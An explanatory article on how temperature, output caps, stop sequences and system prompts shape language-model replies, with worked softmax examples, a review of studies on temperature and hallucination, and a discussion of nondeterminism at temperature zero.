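# Temperature, output caps, stop sequences and system prompts as safeguards for language models

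## What are the four settings, and where does each one act?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train these models and sell access to them through an API, an interface through which a developer's software sends requests and receives replies. The developer of a customer-service assistant, for example, usually doesn't train the model but does control the request, which includes four settings that affect how the assistant behaves. The temperature sets how random the choice of each word is. The output cap is the maximum length of one response. Stop sequences are strings of characters that end the response when they appear in it. The system prompt is written instructions that the developer places before the user's text.

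Developers use these settings against hallucination, runaway generation and adversarial input. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the material the model was working from. Moslonka, Garnier, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, also count nonsensical output, and add that hallucinated text often looks plausible and coherent. For example, a shoe shop's assistant hallucinates if it tells a customer that return postage is free when the shop's policy does not mention postage. Checking for low-probability answers does not reliably catch hallucinations, because models also give high probability to some wrong answers, which Moslonka and colleagues call high-certainty hallucinations.

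Runaway generation is output that continues or repeats far beyond what the task needs. For example, the assistant might answer the question in one sentence and then repeat the same offer of further help forty times.

An adversarial input is text that someone writes to make the system break its intended behaviour, such as a message in which a customer poses as the shop's owner and orders a refund. Hallucination and runaway generation can happen by accident, but someone writing an adversarial input can read the reply and try again with different wording. A setting that makes accidents rare may therefore do little against someone who keeps trying.

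### The generation loop

A model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, one of the models Moslonka and colleagues tested, has 131,072. At each step, the model processes all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The server (the provider's machine and the ordinary software on it) appends that token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

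The model's vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which marks the reply as finished. Generation stops when the sampling step draws that token or when an outside limit ends it. According to Mintlify's hosted copy of the documentation for vLLM, an open-source program for running models, the software turns the new tokens back into text after each sampling step and checks them against the stopping criteria. A request ends when it produces an end-of-sequence token, reaches the maximum length or produces a stop string.

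The request labels each part of the text that the model reads with a role. Anthropic's *Create* documents an interface in which the user's messages have the role "user", the model's earlier replies have the role "assistant", and the system prompt has its own field. In its basic form the interface is stateless, meaning the server keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's software resends the earlier turns and the system prompt each time. OpenAI's equivalent field is called "instructions", and OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes its content as a system or developer message "inserted into the model's context". A system prompt has a privileged label, and providers mean it to outrank the user's messages, but it enters the loop at the same point as they do, as more text for the model to read.

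### Temperature and the softmax formula

Temperature enters the loop between the scores and the draw. The conversion from logits to probabilities uses a function called softmax:

`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)`

Here p_i is the probability that the sampling step draws token i, z_i is the logit of that token, and T is the temperature, a positive number. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The sum in the denominator runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one.

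Suppose that the shoe shop's assistant has written "You can return unworn boots within" and that only three tokens are in serious contention for the next place: "30" with a logit of 4, "14" with a logit of 3 and "60" with a logit of 1. These logits are invented for easy arithmetic. The formula then gives:

| Temperature | "30" | "14" | "60" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | about 3 in 10 million |
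| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

The ratio of two candidates' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so at a given temperature it depends only on the gap between their logits. The logit for "30" is one point higher than the logit for "14", so "30" is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 148 times as likely at 0.2. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their ranking.

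Moslonka and colleagues describe the two extremes of temperature (T). As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, provided that no other token ties with it. As T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely and the output becomes random. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so a temperature setting of zero instead means greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Anthropic's documented range is 0 to 1, with a default of 1.

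Temperature is applied after the model has finished its calculation for each step. For example, Moslonka and colleagues note that when vLLM or OpenAI's API reports token probabilities, they typically come from the raw logits, as if the temperature were 1, whatever value the developer chose for sampling. Temperature affects later steps only through the tokens it helped to select, which become part of the text that the model reads next.

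Two related settings, top-p and top-k, often appear beside temperature. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. At a temperature of 1, a threshold of 0.9 would keep "30" and "14" above and discard "60". Top-k keeps a fixed number k of the most likely tokens. As Belcic and Stryker explain in *What are LLM parameters?*, an IBM guide, temperature adjusts the probabilities of the candidates, whereas top-p restricts which of them can be drawn.

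### One request, followed through the loop

A request for the shoe shop's assistant, with all four settings filled in and Anthropic's names for the fields, could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `model` | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| `system` | You answer customers' questions for a shoe shop. Use only the policy below. If it does not cover the question, say so and offer to pass the customer to a colleague. Write [END] after your answer. Policy: customers may return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery. |
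| `messages` | One message with the role "user": How long do I have to send back a pair of boots? |
| `temperature` | 0.2 |
| `max_tokens` | 300 |
| `stop_sequences` | [END] |

Some newer models no longer accept a temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets a temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error.

The server combines the system prompt with the customer's question, and the model reads both. The policy takes effect at this step, because a competent model gives "30" a higher logit when the text contains "30 days". The sampling step divides the logits by 0.2, converts them to probabilities and draws a token. The server appends the token, and its code checks whether it was the end-of-sequence token, whether the token count has reached 300, and whether the reply now contains [END]. If none of these is true, the loop repeats.

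A good run lasts perhaps twenty or thirty rounds. The model states the 30-day limit and writes [END], the code finds the string, and generation stops. The response includes a stop reason, a field that records why generation ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the possible values. In this run the value is "stop_sequence". If the model had left out the marker and produced its end-of-sequence token instead, the value would be "end_turn", which is the most common one. If the reply had run too long, the code would have cut it off at the 300th token, even in the middle of a word, and the value would be "max_tokens". Other values cover other endings, such as a refusal or a reply that fills the context window (the most text the model can handle at once).

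If the customer had asked about postage and the model had made up an answer, the loop would have run the same way. The model would have generated the invented sentence token by token, followed by [END], and the stop reason would again have been "stop_sequence". None of the checks compares the reply with the policy, although the system prompt explicitly instructs the model to use nothing else.

### Code, probability and text

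The output cap and stop sequences work through ordinary code. A program counts tokens and searches for a string, and barring a bug it does so every time, regardless of what the model has written. Modular's developer handbook, *LLM inference parameters*, describes a stop sequence as a signal for the server to end generation. This is more exact than Anthropic's description of stop sequences as text that will "cause the model to stop generating", which can mislead because the model doesn't decide to stop. The cap takes effect at 300 tokens whatever those tokens are, but the search for [END] has no effect unless the model writes [END]. In the example, only a sentence in the system prompt leads it to do so.

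Temperature is a probabilistic control. Dividing the logits by 0.2 is as dependable as counting tokens, but it only changes the probability of each token. With the invented logits above, the wrong number of days has a probability of 0.67 per cent at that step, so about 67 out of 10,000 customers who ask the question would be told "14 days". A developer can reduce that number by lowering the temperature further, as long as the right token has the highest logit.

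The system prompt consists of written instructions, which change the logits only as far as training has taught the model to act on such text. Current models follow a short, clear instruction in the great majority of ordinary conversations, but no component of the generation loop enforces it.

A customer who types into the shop's chat window supplies only the user message. No wording in that message can raise the output cap from 300 to 3,000 or the temperature from 0.2 to 1, because the server takes those numbers from separate fields that only the developer's software fills in. The system prompt lacks this protection because it and the customer's message reach the model as parts of the same text, distinguished only by role labels, and both influence the same logits. An attacker can therefore try to override the system prompt by writing instructions in the user message.

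### Why a first line of defence

Developers use these settings as a first line of defence mainly because they are convenient. They need no retraining. As Modular notes, they leave the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) unchanged and act only when the model generates a reply. A developer can change a setting in a minute and undo the change just as fast. The settings also cost next to nothing, and the output cap saves money because providers charge by the token. At the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, a cap of 300 tokens limits the output cost of a single reply to 0.6 cents. Only the system prompt adds to the bill, because the model rereads it with each request, but a paragraph of instructions costs very little.

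The developer's software also attaches the same values for these settings to every request, whether the message comes from an ordinary customer, a confused one or an attacker. For a support assistant, Modular recommends an output cap that leaves room for a complete answer but is tight enough to prevent rambling. For short classification tasks, it recommends a cap that is often below 100 tokens.

Developers have to check that the values they set reach the server and mean the same thing there. The output cap is `max_tokens` at Anthropic and `max_output_tokens` at OpenAI. Modular warns that some services ignore or reject particular fields, and that fields with the same name can behave differently across models. Software between the developer and the provider can also stop a setting from taking effect. According to TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a migration guide for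 a library that connects programs to several providers' models, temperature and maximum length now belong in a different part of the code. Left in the old place, they "do nothing at runtime", so a developer who overlooks the change has an assistant without the cap that the code appears to set.

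## Does a lower temperature reduce hallucination?

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its highest-scoring token more often, which reduces hallucination if that token is correct and increases it if the token is wrong. A developer usually can't tell in advance which will happen with a customer's question. In published tests, accuracy on short factual questions fell as temperature rose, and one model had lost more than 25 percentage points by a temperature of 2. Between 0 and 1, the range most developers use, the measured effects on longer texts are small or too noisy to interpret.

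### Three candidate tokens

Suppose that three tokens, A, B and C, are in contention for the next place, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax formula gives them these probabilities:

| Temperature | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | less than 0.001 |

If A is the correct token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of a wrong draw from 33.5 per cent to 13.3 per cent. If B is correct, the same change reduces the chance of a right answer from 24.5 per cent to 11.7 per cent. At a temperature of zero the software always picks A, so when B is correct the assistant gives every customer the wrong answer, whereas at a temperature of 1 it would have answered about one in four correctly.

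Differentiating the softmax formula shows which tokens gain from cooling:

`d(ln p_i)/dT = (m − z_i) / T^2`, where `m = sum_j p_j z_j`

Here m is the average logit, weighted by each token's current probability. As the temperature falls, tokens with logits above m become more likely and those with logits below m become less likely. In the example, m is 1.575 at a temperature of 1, so lowering the temperature makes A more likely and B and C less likely.

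A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens with very low logits. At very high temperatures, these tokens together take a large share of the probability and pull m down, so lowering the temperature from there can raise the probabilities of the second and third candidates as well as the first. As the temperature keeps falling, m approaches the highest logit, and eventually only the top token's probability still rises.

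### Draw errors and preferred errors

A generation step can go wrong in two ways. In a draw error, the highest-scoring token is right but sampling picks a different one. In a preferred error, the highest-scoring token is itself wrong. Lowering the temperature makes draw errors rarer, and greedy decoding eliminates them because it always picks the highest-scoring token. Neither can correct a preferred error, because both leave the ranking of tokens unchanged.

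For example, the shoe shop's policy doesn't cover return postage. Many other shops offer free returns, so a model trained on their web pages may give "free" the highest logit when a customer asks. At a temperature of 1, the assistant might tell most customers who ask that return postage is free, and at zero it would tell all of them. Moslonka and colleagues describe the extreme case, high-certainty hallucinations, in which the wrong token's logit is so far above the others that the model produces it at almost any ordinary temperature.

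A lower temperature can also make a wrong answer more likely, because temperature acts on tokens rather than on meanings. Suppose the correct answer is 30, and the model gives "14" a probability of 0.40, "30" a probability of 0.35 and "thirty" a probability of 0.25. The two correct spellings have 60 per cent of the probability between them. At a temperature of 0.5 that falls to about 54 per cent, and greedy decoding writes "14" every time.

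A draw error can also cause preferred errors later in the reply. Once the sampling step has drawn "14", that number becomes part of the model's input for the rest of the reply. The model may then assign a higher probability to a sentence that explains the 14-day limit than to one that contradicts it, so the reply can continue fluently from the error.

### Short factual answers

In the largest experiment covered here, reported in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) put 8,000 trivia questions to three small open models at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. Two of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained to follow instructions and one not, and the third was Mistral-7B-Instruct. The questions came from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data.

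Accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model on both sets of questions. The untuned Llama model answered 59.2 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and 33.6 per cent at 2.0. The model and questions were the same at both settings, so the difference of 25.6 percentage points is a rough measure of the errors added by more random sampling. Most of the errors at 0.1 must be wrong answers to which the model assigned the highest probability, since there is little randomness at that setting.

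These percentages understate how often the models were right. Cacioli checked 1,200 of the automatic scores by hand and found that the scoring program had missed 30.1 per cent of the matches, mostly because an answer was wordy or used a form of the name that was not on the list of accepted answers. Cacioli argues that this affects every temperature equally, because the same questions produce the same wordy answers throughout. That may not hold at a temperature of 2, where wording varies a lot, so part of the measured fall may come from the scoring.

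The experiment was mainly about confidence, which Cacioli studied using signal detection theory, developed by psychologists to study perception. The theory separates an observer's sensitivity from their response bias. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes one case from another, such as a faint tone from silence. Response bias, or criterion, is how readily the observer answers "yes". Paying people for every tone they report makes them say "yes" more often but doesn't improve their hearing. Cacioli tested whether temperature similarly shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. The evidence was the average log-probability per token of the model's answer, and the cases to distinguish were correct and incorrect answers.

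Sensitivity, measured as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), rose with temperature for every model and question set, by 0.071 to 0.146 over the full range. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Mistral's AUC on TriviaQA, for example, rose from 0.620 to 0.764. The criterion was strongly liberal at low temperature, where wrong answers also tend to have high probabilities, and less liberal at high temperature.

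AUC rose at higher temperatures while accuracy fell. Cacioli attributes the rise to a wider spread of probabilities, so it does not show that the models had better information. Draw errors would help to produce this pattern. A higher temperature adds wrong answers that contain improbable tokens, and these are easy to tell apart from correct answers. At low temperature those errors disappear, and the remaining wrong answers look as probable as the correct ones.

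Cacioli also tested for preferred errors more directly, by feeding fixed answers into the model and reading off their probabilities without sampling. In most conditions, the wrong answer that the model had written itself had a higher average probability than the correct answer. Wrong answers picked at random from elsewhere scored well below the correct ones. The probabilities therefore carry information about which answers are true, but the errors that a model writes are the ones that have high probabilities despite being wrong.

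One reason to discount this result somewhat is that the correct answers came from the question set, often in wording the model would not have used, and unfamiliar wording lowers the probability of a correct answer. Nonetheless, the models did much better when they could see the correct answer among four options. On 2,000 of the trivia questions, the instruction-trained Llama chose correctly 97.5 per cent of the time, Mistral 94.5 per cent and the untuned Llama 80.4 per cent. The wrong options seem to have been too easy to rule out, which would inflate these scores. Still, the scores suggest that changing the text the model reads can move a correct answer to the top of the ranking, which changing the temperature cannot do.

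Renze's earlier paper, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024), found that temperature had no significant effect on accuracy in the moderate range, according to Cacioli's summary. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) cites the same paper to support the claim that higher temperatures typically produce more hallucinations. The two readings are compatible if the harm mostly begins above the moderate range. Renze studied problem solving, however, and a wrong solution is not always a hallucination in the sense of an invented fact.

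### Longer texts

Cooling looks less useful in the two experiments on longer texts. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 25 synthetic résumés to suit job advertisements that they had designed to provoke invention. A program then compared each rewritten job entry with the original and counted four kinds of error:

- a technology that did not exist when the person held the job;
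- cloud-computing products from a provider that the original entry did not mention;
- the loss of more than one bullet point;
- a changed employer or a substantially changed job title.

They ran the test with no defences and again with a set of five defences, at four temperatures.

| Temperature | Errors per résumé, no defences | Standard deviation | Errors per résumé, all defences |
|---|---|---|---|
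| 0 | 2.48 | 3.84 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 2.89 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 2.91 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 3.63 | 0.24 |

Without defences, the coldest setting had the most errors. I would be wrong to read much into that order, however.

 

The standard deviation is larger than the mean at every temperature because a few résumés had many errors and most had few. At temperature zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1 to 4 errors per résumé, which includes the averages at all the other temperatures. Indukuri and Agrawal are also cautious about the trend.

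At temperature zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token at every step, so none of the 62 errors that the program found at that setting came from random sampling. Of these, 55 involved cloud products from the wrong provider. In one case, the model changed a job entry about two Amazon services to describe two Microsoft ones. The job advertisement is part of the text that the model reads, and a request for Microsoft skills raises the logits of Microsoft product names. Lowering the temperature does not remove these errors, because the wrong tokens already have the highest scores.

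The choice of model mattered more than the temperature. At temperature zero and without defences, GPT-4o-mini made 5.36 errors per résumé and Llama-3.1-8B made 4.44, compared with 2.48 for GPT-4.1-nano.

The defences had a much larger effect than changing the temperature. They were written rules in the prompt, a timeline of when technologies appeared, a program that detected foreign cloud products and restored the original text, a count of bullet points, and a second model that reviewed the result. Together they reduced errors to between 0.12 and 0.24 per résumé. This overstates the improvement, because the defence and the scoring used the same code to find foreign cloud products, so the scoring could not find any that the defence had missed. The count of technologies that did not yet exist is a fairer test, since Indukuri and Agrawal scored it with a separate detector. It fell from 7 to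 1 at a temperature of zero and from 8 to 4 at a temperature of 1.

Temperature may matter more once such defences are in place. With all five active, the résumés contained one anachronistic technology at a temperature of 0, one at 0.3, two at 0.7 and four at 1.0. This is what we would expect if the written rules usually make an acceptable token the most likely one, so that more of the remaining errors come from randomly drawing a less likely token. In one example, the model respected the dates at 0, but at 1.0 it credited a bank analyst with using a search technology from 2022 in a job held from 2017 to 2019. However, the difference between one error and four across 25 résumés could easily be chance.

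In the other experiment on longer texts, reported in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe molecules in ordinary language, given only a string of characters encoding each molecule's structure. A scoring model estimated how closely each description agreed with a reference. Averaged over five collections of molecules, factual consistency was 7.93 per cent at a temperature of 0.1, 7.92 at 0.3, 7.96 at 0.5, 7.73 at 0.7 and 6.82 at 0.9.

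Consistency was lower at the highest temperature than at the lowest, but almost all of the drop came above 0.7. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 made no difference, and on one collection the score was slightly higher at 0.9 than at 0.1. Scores were very low at every temperature. In the same paper, a model trained on chemistry texts reached 20.89 per cent, a far larger gain than any change in temperature produced.

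The reference descriptions were unverified output from MolT5, another language model, which specialises in describing molecules. A correct description could therefore score badly if MolT5 had mentioned different properties, so the percentages are better read as agreement with MolT5 than as the share of true statements.

### Why the measurements differ

Part of the difference in results comes from the range of temperatures tested. Cacioli went up to 2.0, twice the maximum that Anthropic documents, while the experiments on résumés and molecules stopped at 1.0 and 0.9. High temperatures do disproportionate damage because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose a correct token's score is 25 points higher than that of each of 100,000 unsuitable tokens. The chance of drawing any unsuitable token is about 1 in 700,000 at a temperature of 1, and 27 per cent at a temperature of 2. A large fall in accuracy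 between 0.1 and 2.0 is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would gain by moving from 0.7 to 0.2.

The mix of errors also differs by task. When a model ranks the correct trivia answer first, it can get the question wrong only by sampling a lower-ranked answer, so raising the temperature noticeably increases errors. The résumé task pushed the model towards a particular kind of invention, and the molecule task required facts that an 8-billion-parameter general model mostly could not supply. In both of these tasks, the output the model ranked highest was wrong so often that random sampling added few errors.

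Length has a more complicated effect. If each token carries a 0.5 per cent chance of a harmful draw, a three-token answer has a 1.5 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 256-token description has a 72 per cent chance. This suggests that longer texts should be more sensitive to temperature. But one harmful draw makes a trivia answer wrong, whereas it may spoil only one statement in a long description and barely change the description's overall score.

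The experiments also measured different things. The trivia scoring accepted only exact or near matches to a list of names, so a correct answer worded differently could count as wrong. The résumé program could detect only the products and technologies on its lists, so a model that made the same false claim in vaguer words at a higher temperature might have scored better without being more truthful. The molecule score depended on whatever text another model had written.

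All three experiments used small models, much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026, and a stronger model may rank a wrong answer first less often. For the shoe shop, a low temperature is still a sensible choice for the question about the return period. The policy states the answer, a competent model ranks "30" first, and lowering the temperature removes most of the remaining risk. A low temperature doesn't offer that protection on the question about postage.

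### Disagreement between repeated samples

Cooling also has a cost. If a developer asks the model the same question ten times and gets several different answers, at least some of them are likely to be wrong. This gives a warning without any need for a reference document. Low temperature suppresses the warning, because it makes the ten answers agree whether or not they are right. (It can also make some models more prone to repeat themselves in a loop.)

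The standard measure of this disagreement is semantic entropy. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, describe how to compute it. The software draws N answers, sorts them into groups with the same meaning, and applies the formula:

`SE = − sum_k q_k ln(q_k)`

Here q_k is the share of the N answers that fall into group k. If seven of ten answers to the customer are "30 days", two are "14 days" and one is "60 days", the semantic entropy is about 0.80. If all ten agree, it is zero. Because answers are grouped by meaning, "30 days" and "thirty days" count as agreement.

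Lowering the temperature quickly removes the signal. Suppose that A, B and C in the three-token example each lead to an answer with a different meaning. The chance that ten independent samples all give answer A is 1.7 per cent at a temperature of 1, 24 per cent at 0.5 and 93 per cent at 0.2. If B were the correct answer, a developer sampling at 0.2 would usually see ten identical wrong replies.

Even at a temperature of 1, agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence that they are true. Pawar and colleagues tested several detection methods on seven sets of tasks with four models, normally drawing ten answers per question at that temperature. On many of the questions where the model hallucinated, all the answers fell into a single group, so their semantic entropy was zero. The share of hallucinated questions for which this happened ranged from 39 per cent on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous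 questions, to 99 per cent on a set of financial summaries.

Some of that agreement may come from how the software sorted the answers. It grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and two summaries that differ in a single figure can have almost identical embeddings. But the answers would also agree if the model kept making the same error, and a finer sorting method could not detect that. With GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, standard semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.62 across the seven sets, so it was often no better than chance at separating hallucinated answers from sound ones.

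Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher temperatures did not consistently improve hallucination detection, even though they made the samples more diverse. The clearest contrast they report is for a trained classifier that combines disagreement between samples with the probabilities of individual tokens. On HotpotQA, where questions require the model to combine several facts, the classifier's average AUC rose from 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. Over the same range, its average AUC on AmbigQA fell from 0.700 to 0.461, which is worse than chance.

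Extra variety in a model's answers can mislead when a question is ambiguous. One AmbigQA question asks how many members a criminal jury has, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives different numbers on different attempts may be right every time. A higher temperature can also cause the model to sample wrong answers to a question it would otherwise have answered correctly, which makes the correct answer look doubtful. These results come from about 200 questions in each of the two sets, and the best temperature for another task could easily be different.

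Token probabilities can sometimes reveal an error when all the samples agree. Pawar and colleagues found that, in these cases, the typical hallucinated answer had higher token-level uncertainty than the typical sound answer on six of the seven sets. The overlap was large, though, with between 21 and 56 per cent of the hallucinated answers, depending on the set, having lower uncertainty than the median sound answer.

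The performance of detectors that read a model's internal workings varies more regularly with temperature. Binkowski and colleagues trained simple classifiers on attention maps, which record how strongly each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. They tested the classifiers on trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, using equal numbers of hallucinated and sound answers at each temperature. All the classifiers performed better at higher temperatures. The researchers suggest that hallucinations at high temperature may differ in character from those at low temperature, which would fit a larger share of draw errors. This method does not compare repeated samples, and it needs access to the model's internals, which developers using a commercial API normally lack.

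A developer can avoid some of the trade-off by using two temperatures. The software can use 0.2 for the reply that the customer sees, and a higher temperature for a separate batch of answers that serves only as a check. Ten extra answers require roughly ten times as much output as one, so this makes more sense for a refund decision than for a question about opening hours. The developer would also have to choose the checking temperature and the warning threshold by testing them on the shop's own questions, because the settings that worked best on HotpotQA were among the worst on AmbigQA.

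## Does temperature zero make answers repeatable, and which models still accept it?

Temperature zero makes a model's replies more alike across runs, but on a shared server it does not make them identical. In one 2025 experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. Many of the newest commercial models no longer accept the setting. Recent Claude models return an error for some values, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the field. The GPT-6 models support it only with reasoning switched off, which the most capable of them do not allow.

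### Rounding and batches

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. This assumes that the model computes exactly the same logits on each run, and on a busy server it often doesn't.

Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20. The result is 0, because the computer has too few digits to record the added 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A logit is the result of a very large number of additions, and doing them in a different order usually changes only its last digits.

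The order of additions changes because servers process many customers' requests together in a batch. The programs that carry out each operation on the chip, called kernels, use an order that is fast for the size of the batch. A question about boots may share a batch with two other requests at three in the morning and with sixty at noon. The text of the other requests does not enter the reply, but the number of requests can affect the rounding.

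Many engineers had instead blamed parallel parts of the chip finishing in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Thinking Machines' answer that the calculation for a typical reply contains almost no steps that would let this happen. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, agree that the kernels give the same result whenever the whole batch is the same. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, still list the scheduling of parallel work among the causes. The disagreement matters for fixing the problem because a provider can control how its kernels handle batches much more easily than the timing of thousands of parallel operations.

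### Near-ties and what follows them

A rounding difference changes a greedy reply only where two tokens nearly tie for first place. If rounding can move each logit by at most e, the top token stays first whenever it leads the next one by more than 2e. Suppose e is 0.01. If "30" leads "14" by a whole point, rounding can't make the assistant give the wrong number of days. But if "can" has a logit of 5.02 and "may" has 5.01, either word could come first. The wording of a reply is therefore usually less stable than a fact whose token has a large lead. A fact can be just as unstable when its top tokens nearly tie, as they might for return postage, which the shop's policy doesn't mention.

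Fu and colleagues measured how much token probabilities shift when the same question is run on several kinds of chip and in batches with different prompts. They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and compared the probabilities up to the point where the replies diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, and those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The softmax formula predicts most of this pattern. At a temperature of 1, a small change d in one token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d, which is 0.25d when p is 0.5 and about 0.01d when p is 0.99.

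Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the next logits differ by far more than a rounding error. A reply that begins "You may" and one that begins "Unworn boots" will probably continue differently, even if both give the answer as 30 days.

Longer replies have more places to diverge. If each token had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of changing between runs, a 30-token answer would change about 3 per cent of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 63 per cent of the time. In practice, changes cluster where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied, so this is only a rough guide.

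### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero to a model running on the open-source program vLLM. The model gave 80 distinct replies, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

The company then replaced the kernels for three operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is good evidence that batching caused the variation in that set-up, since the company did not have to reduce the chip's parallel processing.

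The fix slows inference, and providers still have to choose to accept that, although the slowdown is shrinking. A test job that took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source serving program, with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) pads the computation to a constant shape so that it can still use the ordinary fast kernels. It processed 15 to 324 per cent more work in a given time than batch-invariant inference did.

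The figure of eighty replies in a thousand runs comes from one prompt, so it is not a general rate. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Qwen3-8B answered a fixed prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The reply changed from token 58 onwards in a batch of eight, but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. To learn how often its own assistant varies, the shop would have to send its own questions repeatedly, at busy and quiet times.

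### Other causes of variation

Replies can also differ when a server reuses stored work from an earlier request, which servers do to save time when many requests begin with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports such differences even when every request was sent alone, so that batches could not vary. The shoe shop's requests are good candidates for this reuse because they all begin with the same system prompt.

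The number format also affects repeatability. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on identical hardware in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. The output differed for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and question set. A provider that changes format, perhaps to cut costs, could therefore change most of its greedy replies without retraining the model. Providers can also update a model without changing its name.

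These differences can affect test scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that evaluation suites commonly treat greedy decoding as repeatable. If a developer tries two system prompts once each and one scores three points higher, the server may have caused the difference, not the prompts.

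### Repeatable errors

An assistant that always gives the same answer to the same prompt also repeats its errors, such as telling customers that return postage is free when it isn't. This repeatability helps the developer reproduce the error and check whether a new system prompt removes it. However, the result may not hold for a customer who words the question differently, because the model then starts from different text.

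A system can also be repeatable without being greedy. Sampling software generates its random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. LMSYS's deterministic mode lets a developer set a seed for each request, so a reply sampled at a temperature of 1 can be reproduced exactly. Developers can therefore replay any sample while keeping the variety that makes repeated samples useful for detecting hallucinations. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic inference because the spread of a model's answers is worth keeping. I think seeds answer much of that objection, at least for testing.

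### Which models still accept a temperature

| Model | What happens to a temperature of 0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only when reasoning effort is "none" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored |
| Later Gemini generations | Error, according to Google's plans |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Fable 5.1 | Error |
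| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accepted |

The reasoning effort setting influences how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless this setting is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra defaults to "medium", so developers must switch reasoning off before they can set a temperature for it. The instruction also covers log-probabilities, so developers who keep reasoning on lose the token probabilities that some hallucination checks need.

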